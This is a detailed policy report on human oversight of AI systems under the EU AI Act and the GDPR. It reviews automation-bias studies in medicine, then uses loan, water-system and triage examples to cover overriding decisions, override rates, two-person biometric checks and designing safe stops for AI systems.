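An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, suggests that even very experienced professionals often fail to correct wrong AI outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

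Overseers have done better in newer studies. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The researchers found that adopting the wrong prediction had harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in only 12 of those 120. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong on their own.

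*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often physicians accepted wrong AI answers and rejected right ones. The 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, made 736 decisions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. When the AI was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched 64% of the time.

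AI advice can also mislead experts more often than it corrects them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to the side the AI's estimate was on. This corrected a wrong judgement in 29 cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 38.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest evidence on under-reliance, the tendency to reject correct outputs. It reanalyses more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people from ten datasets, covering tasks including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and the prediction of rearrest. People kept a correct first answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed with it, but accepted the AI's correction only 34% of the time when it rightly disagreed.

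The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. In 1,000 cases, people would have saved about 104 decisions from the AI's errors and lost about 139 that the AI had right. This is the loan officer's problem in real data. These figures are averages, and in some of the datasets people using AI advice did better than the AI alone. Still, when the two disagreed, people overrode the AI 80% of the time when it was wrong (the hit rate) and 66% of the time when it was right (the false-alarm rate), which gives a signal-detection sensitivity of only about 0.4. People mostly kept their first answers, whether or not those answers were right.

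The mammography and lung studies differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to one cause. The radiologists and the pathologists could both examine the original images, so access to the evidence was not enough by itself to ensure that they noticed errors. Dratsch and colleagues built up the radiologists' trust before planting errors, while the lung pathologists faced the mistakes of a working system, which might have been easier to recognise. Comparisons within a single study, where researchers change one feature at a time, provide better evidence of what helps.

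### Who judges first

An overseer who forms an opinion before seeing the output has something to compare it with. The people in Berger and colleagues' data and the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all did this, and they resisted most wrong advice. Forming an opinion first also led them to ignore a good deal of correct advice.

Medical trials don't clearly favour giving doctors the AI's opinion before or after they form their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors didn't clearly outperform the AI alone in either case.

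Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI assess each case independently and, if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this by recombining decisions from the existing data, and found it about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

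Under Article 14, though, this method has a drawback, which is that it lets more wrong outputs through. The tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. In the same 1,000 cases, the method would overturn about 61 correct outputs instead of 139, but let 69 wrong ones through instead of 26, because people independently make many of the same mistakes as the AI. It still makes fewer errors overall, because the AI is right far more often than it is wrong and the tie-breakers usually confirm its correct answers. A bank that considers all errors equally bad should probably prefer this method, but a hospital mainly concerned with the system's rare and dangerous mistakes might not.

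### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Article 14(4)(c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A provider can support this by showing the system's reasons, but these help overseers detect a wrong output only if they look worse than the reasons given for a correct one.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as part of a ranked list of five possibilities. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 above those given little or no explanation.

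The researchers attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to judge whether the AI was right, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 80% of cases with the ranked list, but in about 30% with either step-by-step reasoning or the plain diagnosis. The reasoning did not help them reject more errors than the plain diagnosis did. Some of its advantage came from the AI being right more often, in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

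The harm from the ranked list is clearer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list falsely seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. A provider that adds alternatives to a screen to encourage critical thinking could therefore discourage it.

Berger and colleagues included 16 versions of AI advice with explanations and found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

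Explanations can help or hinder people in noticing errors, as citations illustrate. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the sources kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. But the pattern makes sense, because a source the AI selected can expose an error or make it more convincing, and the reader has to work out which.

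Checking an output also has to be practical. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. A loan officer who can open the applicant's bank statement with one click is more likely to find an error in the recorded income than one who must request the statement from another department.

### Signals that an output is doubtful

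An overseer can't use a general accuracy figure, such as "95% correct", to identify which outputs are wrong, but a warning about a particular output might help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians who had AI training, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw the advice alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average verdict of three other AI models.

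The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers introduced both cues together, so the result does not show which one worked. The traffic light seems the more likely cause because only it distinguished one case from another. It also drew on other models, which may flag errors that the original model would repeat with full confidence. A provider that displays only the system's own confidence score does not give the overseer this independent check.

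Such a light also misses some errors and raises some false alarms. Overseers may come to trust a green light as uncritically as they once trusted the output, and an attacker who can manipulate the system may be able to manipulate the light too.

Overseers' confidence is a poor guide to whether an output is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested it and 40.0% when the AI was wrong. Part of that gap may reflect cases that are hard for everyone. But the clinicians' confidence did not match the AI's accuracy, so a deployer cannot rely on overseers to feel unsure when the system is wrong.

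### Rare errors, tiredness and haste

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a good product would. The advice was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms and for half of the cases in the traffic-light trial, but for only about 2% of the assisted readings in the lung study. The rarer a system's errors are, the harder it is for an overseer to improve on it, for two reasons. First, wrong objections can outnumber the errors caught. If the bank's system made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the officer from the first example would catch six but change 99 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving the bank with 103 wrong decisions instead of 10. Second, an officer who learns that errors are rare will sensibly object less often, and will then miss more of those that occur.

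Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can miss cues in front of them because of lapses in attention, motivation or training. The clearest evidence on attention is Anthropic's test of approval requests, in which testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The test did not separate the effects of tiredness and habit, but shorter shifts and a change of task are reasonable precautions against both.

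Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. There were too few such cases for more than descriptive statistics.

### Evidence the system did not have

An overseer who sees only the data the system used is poorly placed to notice errors in it. If an applicant's income is wrong in the database, an officer who checks only that database cannot detect the error, however attentive they are.

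The JRC experiment had this limitation by design, because its AI used only characteristics that the professionals also saw, such as age, education, income and an interview score. In the interviews, professionals said they could add most by judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. They may have overestimated that ability. Even so, a phone call to the applicant, a physical examination or a second sensor can reveal errors that even the most careful review of the original data would miss.

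A provider can therefore give the overseer a way to contradict the system if the overseer's screen includes a link to the original documents or a field for information the system never received. An explanation of the score doesn't do this, because it repeats the system's assessment of the case.

### What "remaining aware" of automation bias achieves

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric, because the provider must make this awareness possible while the deployer employs the people who need it.

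Training and warnings are the obvious measures, but the evidence for both is weak. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered ChatGPT advice on six cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The training did not prevent the errors from lowering scores, though it may have reduced their effect, which the trial could not measure because it had no untrained group.

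Warnings have similar limits. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. The professionals in the JRC experiment knew the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced their choices.

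One likely reason is that being aware of a tendency doesn't show an overseer which output is wrong. A physician may know that AI makes mistakes but not whether it has made one about this patient. A general warning can make overseers more suspicious, but that mainly lowers their threshold for overriding an output. In the loan example, it could move the officer to the last row of the table, where the officer catches ten more errors but spoils 137 more correct decisions. Article 14(4)(b) mentions only over-reliance, so a provider that follows it literally might ignore the risk of overriding correct outputs.

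The word "remain" in (b) suggests something lasting, such as cues that appear while the overseer is working, although on a narrow reading a chapter in the manual and a training video would be enough. These experiments give a provider little basis for claiming that awareness alone makes oversight effective. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, so providers will apparently be expected to measure the bias as well as tell overseers about it.

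The professionals in the JRC study also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Feedback could improve sensitivity itself, because it would teach overseers what the system's errors look like. In lending, however, officers will learn of their mistaken approvals when borrowers fail to repay, but almost never of their mistaken refusals, because the bank does not see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank would have to re-examine a sample of refusals to find those mistakes.

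## Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output

An overseer who notices a wrong output can protect people only if they can also change what happens next. Under Article 14(4)(d), an overseer can disregard an output, override it, or reverse it once someone has acted on it. Each action needs different information and affects different systems, so a provider should not put all three behind one button.

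### One refused loan

Take an invented case. A self-employed translator applies to a bank for €15,000. She earned €42,000 last year, but someone typed €4,200 into the bank's database, so the scoring system gives her 480 points out of 1,000. The bank's cut-off is 550, and the system proposes a refusal. What the loan officer needs depends on when the officer steps in and what the officer knows:

| | Disregard | Override | Reverse |
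|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The officer distrusts the score and wants to judge the application without it | The officer has found the typing error and wants to approve the loan | The refusal went out three weeks ago, and the translator has complained |
| Input | Her tax return and bank statements | The same documents, plus the score and the income behind it | Her complaint, the original file, and what the refusal led to |
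| Control | A command that takes the application out of the automatic process | A field for a different decision, which the system cannot overwrite | A command that withdraws the refusal and reopens the application |
| Record | That the officer did not use the score, and why | Both decisions, the reason, the officer's name and the time | The original decision, its effects and each repair |
| Whom or what to notify | The program that sends out refusals | Every system that received the score or the refusal | The translator, and everyone who acted on the refusal |

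The officer needs no control to disregard a score if nothing happens until the officer decides. But if the system sends out every refusal at five o'clock unless someone objects, the refusal goes out even if the officer is still reading the tax return, so the officer needs a control that can hold it.

An officer who has already seen the score of 480 may also find it hard to forget. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on human review of automated decisions, warns of anchoring, in which the first information a person sees shapes their later judgement. The bank could avoid this by passing the file to a colleague who has not seen the score.

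### When the old score survives elsewhere

Suppose the officer overrides the refusal and the translator gets her loan. The night before, the bank had copied the latest scores to the department that sets overdraft limits and to an insurer in the same group, and it does not tell either of them about the override. A week later the overdraft department halves her limit because of her score of 480, while the officer's screen still shows an approved loan and a closed case.

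The error can also recur. If the officer changes only the decision, the database will still contain the income of €4,200, and the next routine rescoring will produce another low score. The officer therefore has to be able to correct the recorded income as well as the decision.

The simplest remedy is to keep the decision in one place and have other systems look it up there, which leaves no copies to correct. Where copies are unavoidable, the bank needs a list of every recipient, and each recipient should confirm that it has applied the correction. An expiry date on the score limits the damage if a recipient misses the correction. The provider will have to build much of this, because a loan officer cannot correct a copy in a system they don't know exists.

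In practice, copies of a record are kept after the original is deleted. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, describes a German example. The public insolvency register kept a record of a person's discharge from remaining debts for six months, but private credit agencies kept the same information for three years under their code of conduct. During that time, the information continued to count against people when lenders assessed them. The Court ruled that the agencies may not keep the information longer than the public register does.

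Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That should cover the translator's income. It less clearly covers a score that an officer overrode without finding any incorrect data, so a bank should not rely on this rule alone to ensure that an override is applied to every copy of a score.

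### Reversal needs a delay or a way back

By the time the bank withdraws its refusal, the translator may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the flat she needed the money for. The bank can refund the extra interest but cannot get the flat back. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the starker example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. Police may release a suspect once a person has assessed the case, but they cannot undo the arrest.

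A deployer that wants reversal to work therefore has to delay the output's effect or prepare a way to undo it. The bank could hold each refusal for two working days, so that an officer can withdraw it before the translator hears of it. However, applicants whom the bank was right to refuse would also wait two days longer before trying another lender. For approvals, the best time for a delay is before the bank pays out, because cancelling an unpaid loan is far easier than recovering money the borrower has spent. Where the delay itself would do harm, as with an emergency welfare payment, the agency could pay at once and decide in advance how it would correct a mistake.

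Uber's treatment of its drivers illustrates the harm of letting a system act before a person reviews its decision. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the company's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated Uber's conduct from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that the company had deactivated drivers without warning. The authority's deputy chair said a person should have reviewed such decisions first.

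The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed. A driver who gets an account back after a month has still lost a month's income from it. Low ratings build up slowly, so Uber could have given those drivers notice and time to respond. Suspected fraud is harder, because waiting might allow more of it. A short suspension followed by prompt human review would at least limit the harm to an innocent driver.

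### What the officer needs from the organisation

An officer with the right controls may still be unable to use them. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to reduce the risk. An employer can undermine each of these conditions without changing the software.

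Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Poland's public employment offices used a profiling algorithm, not necessarily AI in today's sense, to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to depart from the result.

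Fear of punishment made this worse. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, citing research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, describes a handbook that told the Polish advisers the system recorded every change. A trainer warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and because they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely went against the algorithm.

Recording overrides is still necessary because nobody can correct the copies or audit the decisions without a record. The problem in Poland was that advisers risked having to justify changing a profile but apparently not accepting a wrong one. A bank can reduce this imbalance by also asking officers to explain a random sample of the decisions in which they followed the score.

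Officers may feel the same pressure without any warning from a trainer. If an officer approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, the bank can blame the officer, whereas the blame for following a wrong score is likely to fall on the system or on nobody. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends that organisations not punish reviewers for mistakes, but also says that incorrect decisions may have consequences for them. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but a workable compromise is to judge every decision, whether it overrides or follows the score, by what the officer knew at the time.

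Targets can discourage overrides even when no manager forbids them. Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because management set targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. A loan officer with 40 files to close by evening faces similar pressure if following the score takes one click and departing from it requires a form that takes 20 minutes.

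Officers also need access to the case file, and sometimes to facts outside it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, although the reviewer can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another example, a manager realises that an alert refers to the wrong employee but has never received instructions for changing the entry. The manager may have the authority to correct it, but cannot do so without those instructions.

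Finally, officers need a workable alternative to the system's output. Before the bank bought its scoring system, an officer with some doubts about the translator might have offered her €10,000 or asked for another year's accounts. If the new screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", an officer with the same doubts will probably let the refusal stand. The bank also needs staff who can still assess an application by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm, mainly to keep them alert, but the practice would also help preserve this skill.

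### What override rates can show

A bank that wants to know whether its officers really can depart from the score will probably begin by counting how often they do. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends this count as a starting point for further investigation. It cannot settle the matter, because very different situations can produce the same rate. Each row of this invented table covers 1,000 loan decisions:

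| Situation | System's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, alert officers | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Poor system, passive officers | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 97 |
| Bad system, alert officers | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| Good system, distrustful officers | 20 | 10 | 190 | 20% | 200 |

In 2017, police in Durham, in the UK, began using a tool called HART, which classed suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS describes this as a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but a low override rate alone does not establish that, since officers would also rarely override a tool that was usually right.

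A high override rate does not prove that oversight is effective. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers often rejected the AI's clear preference, but its bias still affected their choices as a group.

To tell the rows of the table apart, the bank needs to know the correct answer for a sample of decisions, including some that nobody overrode. Until then, comparisons between officers are more informative than the overall override rate. If the bank assigns files at random, every officer should see roughly the same share of errors. So if one officer overrides none of 1,000 outputs while colleagues override about 40 each, the system's quality doesn't explain the difference, though the bank would still have to find out who is right.

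If overrides nearly stop in the week after a manager complains about "unnecessary deviations", the complaint is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in the software. The bank should also count refusals that officers change to approvals separately from approvals they change to refusals. An officer who only changes approvals to refusals may just be applying a stricter lending policy.

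Setting a target for the override rate would be a mistake. If managers demanded overrides in 3% of cases, officers would override 3% of files, whether or not the system was wrong about them. Even without a target, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warns, monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. A bank should therefore tell its officers what it is counting and why.

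### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR provides a test of whether human involvement in a decision is genuine and, unlike Article 14, already applies. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

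Data protection authorities consider a decision still subject to Article 22 of the GDPR if a person gives it only a perfunctory signature. Their guidelines, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes them, require oversight that is meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider other information besides the automated result. An Austrian court has ruled that an organisation must train its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

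The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, better known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weighting secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

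The Court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. The Court also noted that SCHUFA's argument would leave applicants without an explanation, because the agency would not have to explain a score if it had not officially made a decision, and the bank generally did not know how the agency had calculated it.

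The Court treated the score's practical effect as enough, without asking whether anyone at the bank had read the file or could have departed from the score. This suggests that a score may fall under Article 22 even when officers have the power to override it, if they almost never use that power. However, the ruling sets no percentage, and its finding about "almost all cases" concerned only applications with low scores. A bank with few overrides could reply that its officers examine each file and agree with the score for their own reasons, but it would need good records to prove this.

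A later ruling makes it easier for applicants to ask for a reversal. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they had actually applied to a person, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). An organisation that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or court rather than refuse to answer. An explanation that mentioned an income of €4,200 would let the translator spot the error immediately.

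Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the part a person plays in a decision about someone, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns people's ability to oversee a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. A bank can comply with one and not the other. If its officers review every application thoroughly but nobody can stop the scoring system, their decisions are probably outside Article 22, but the oversight lacks one of the abilities in Article 14(4). Article 22 may permit the system to decide alone if the applicant explicitly consents and the bank reviews refusals on request, but the bank would still need overseers under the AI Act. Article 22 is normally irrelevant to the AI that controls a town's water mains, because that system sets valves and does not make decisions about individuals.

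A company can avoid the restrictions of Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer, so it has a reason to exaggerate what the reviewer does. Levitina points out that the company might then also stop telling people about the automation, which would make a sham review very hard to detect. Article 14 of the AI Act gives companies less reason to exaggerate, because adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

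Article 22 of the GDPR may still change. The European Commission has proposed replacing the article's prohibition with a more permissive rule, which EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, criticised. The proposal is part of a Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR, separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's requirements. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

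### Two people for one match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it, so either reviewer can block the system's output. If a stadium's system identifies a visitor as a banned fan and one of the two reviewers disagrees, the stadium may not turn the visitor away on the basis of that match.

A police force cannot decide for itself that the double check is disproportionate, because the exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum must come from EU or national law. Even where a law makes that exception, the rest of Article 14 applies, so an overseer must still be able to reject a match. These four areas probably include many of the most consequential uses of the technology, so the number of people the rule protects will depend heavily on how often national laws make the exception.

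A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only four (20% of 20), so the second check would catch four-fifths of the first reviewer's mistakes. But some false matches are much harder to spot than others. Suppose 20 of the 100 involve people who look almost identical, and each reviewer confirms 80% of those and 5% of the other 80. Each still confirms 20 in total (16 + 4), but both now confirm about 13 of the same ones, so the second check catches only about a third of the first reviewer's mistakes.

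In this calculation, the reviewers do not influence each other, and nothing on the screen influences them both. In practice, two people who see the same photographs labelled "94% match" start from the same suggestion. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites a British study in which police officers in London overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition. Two officers who share that belief are likely to approve many of the same false matches. If the second officer can also see that the first has confirmed a match, the second may do little more than countersign it.

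The word "separately" suggests that each reviewer must reach their own conclusion, which would rule out a supervisor who only signs off a colleague's work. The paragraph does not require them to use different evidence, and AESIA mainly advises deployers to include the double check in their procedures. A careful deployer would hide the match score and the first verdict from the second reviewer. It would also give at least one reviewer evidence the system did not use, such as an identity document or an image from another camera. It could also adapt a Dutch suggestion by mixing the system's matches with randomly chosen pairs of faces, so that reviewers cannot assume the system proposed every pair they see.

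Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches. If each reviewer confirms 90% of true matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both confirm only 81%. That loss is reasonable when a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. It is harder to justify in a search for a missing child, where following up a false match may take a few minutes and rejecting a true one could mean losing the child's trail.

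## Stopping the system and reaching a safe state

Correcting outputs one at a time works only while most of them are right. If an update made the bank's scoring system misread every applicant's income, loan officers could not override refusals fast enough to keep up, and someone would have to halt the system. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers to make halting possible, but it does not specify how to design a stop or define a safe state.

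### What a stop has to specify

For the AI system that controls a town's water mains, a usable stop procedure would settle six things:

- what halts (the AI's control of the valves, but not the pressure sensors or alarms);
- where the halt takes effect (in the valve controllers, which then refuse the AI's commands, including any already on their way);
- who may order it (the overseer on shift, without asking a manager, and any engineer standing at a valve);
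- on what evidence (a pressure reading above a set limit, or two sensors that disagree);
- how fast it must work (within the time budget, counting the 20 seconds needed to bring the pressure down);
- what takes over (fixed valve settings that keep water flowing until staff can adjust the valves by hand).

The more a mistaken stop would cost, the more evidence an overseer should need before stopping the system. Suppose a stop costs the water company €2,000 in extra staff time and a burst pipe costs €100,000. If stopping reliably prevents the burst, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a burst exceeds 2,000 ÷ 100,000, or 2%. An overseer who waited until a burst was more likely than not would wait far too long. But if the stop also cut off a factory's water, raising the cost of the stop to €60,000, the overseer would need to think a burst more than 60% likely. Making a stop less harmful lets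 overseers use it earlier and on weaker evidence.

### Three ways to halt a machine

Machine builders have long distinguished between kinds of stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories:

- category 0 removes the power at once;
- category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power;
- category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and keeps the power on.

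Category 0 suits a machine that becomes harmless without electricity, such as a heater. A fast centrifuge with electric brakes needs category 1, because cutting the power first would leave it spinning for longer. Category 2 suits a robot arm that needs its motors to hold up a heavy part, but the arm can move again if the controller holding it still is faulty.

The standard covers machinery, but software can be stopped in similar ways. Ending a program at once is fast but may leave half-written records. Letting it finish the current record first avoids that, but takes longer. Pausing it with its memory and connections intact makes it easier to investigate and restart, although a paused program still holds its passwords.

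*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law provides for halting dangerous technology, gives examples of abrupt stops that do harm. An escalator that halts instantly can throw its riders forward, so operators use a gradual "glide stop" when there is no emergency. In a chemical plant, cutting the power without regard to the reaction under way can release the gas that the shutdown was supposed to contain, so staff have to shut the plant down in a fixed order.

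### A safe state for four systems

A provider can work out a safe state for its system by asking what harm could follow in the minutes and days after a halt.

Different parts of a surgical robot may need different kinds of stop. An electric cutting tool should lose power at once. The arm holding it should stop moving but stay in position, using either remaining power or mechanical brakes, because a sagging arm could injure the patient. The surgeon must then be able to release and withdraw the instruments by hand, even if the electricity has failed. The robot is in a safe state once it can no longer cut or move by itself and the team can reach the patient. The team must also be able to finish the operation without it.

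A credit-scoring service can usually stop at once without causing immediate harm. The danger is in how other programs respond when no score arrives. If the bank's software treats a missing score as zero, it will refuse every applicant. If it approves applications by default, the bank will lend without checking anyone. In a safe state, the service produces no new scores, the bank's software marks open applications as undecided, and no letters go out. The bank should also hold unsent decisions based on recent scores, since the fault may have begun before anyone noticed it.

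A hospital triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, is harder to stop safely. If the ranking freezes, the screen still looks current, but new arrivals do not appear and a patient who gets worse does not move up. A blank screen would at least alert the staff, but they would lose information they need. A better design removes the ranking, shows when the ranking stopped, and keeps each patient's name, arrival time and recorded symptoms. If the fault is minor, the hospital may do better to bring in a second nurse before halting the tool, much as a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine stops moving.

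Stopping an AI agent can leave a transaction half finished. Suppose the bank uses an agent that assesses loan applications and carries out the approved loans. The translator from the earlier example is borrowing €15,000, of which €9,000 will repay an older loan at another bank. The agent records the new debt, but an officer stops it before it sends the repayment. The translator now owes €24,000 instead of €15,000, and interest accrues on both loans.

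Database designers avoid this problem by grouping changes so that they all take effect or none do, but that rarely works across two banks. Instead, the agent's program should record, before each step, how to complete it and how to undo it. On a stop, the program starts no new loans, and for each open one it either sends the repayment or cancels the new debt. Sending the repayment makes sense if the agent is merely slow, and cancelling makes sense if it may have approved the wrong people. The program refers unclear cases to an officer. Software with fixed rules should do this work, because distrust of the model may be the reason for the stop.

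*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. The safe state therefore has to come before any irreversible action, which is another reason to delay payments briefly.

A safe state also has to last. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. As Perez recounts, hand brakes and air brakes together held it in place. That night a locomotive caught fire, and the firefighters shut off the engine, which had been supplying the air brakes. The pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The parked train had seemed safe, but it depended on a running engine. Similarly, a robot arm that holds its position on battery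 power depends on the battery, and a paused agent may depend on a payment reservation that expires after 30 minutes.

### What takes over

A documented fallback may have too little capacity. The bank's three reviewers have 1,260 minutes a day between them. If the scoring system stops and each application takes 12 minutes to decide by hand, they can handle 105 of the 600 that arrive each day, and the backlog grows by 495 a day. The bank could probably tolerate this for a day or two if it took urgent cases first.

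An emergency department can tolerate far less delay. If 20 patients arrive each hour and each assessment takes a nurse five minutes, one nurse can assess 12 patients an hour and falls behind by eight, while two nurses can assess 24. A hospital that went from two triage nurses to one after buying the tool therefore needs a second nurse who can start within minutes and still knows how to triage without it.

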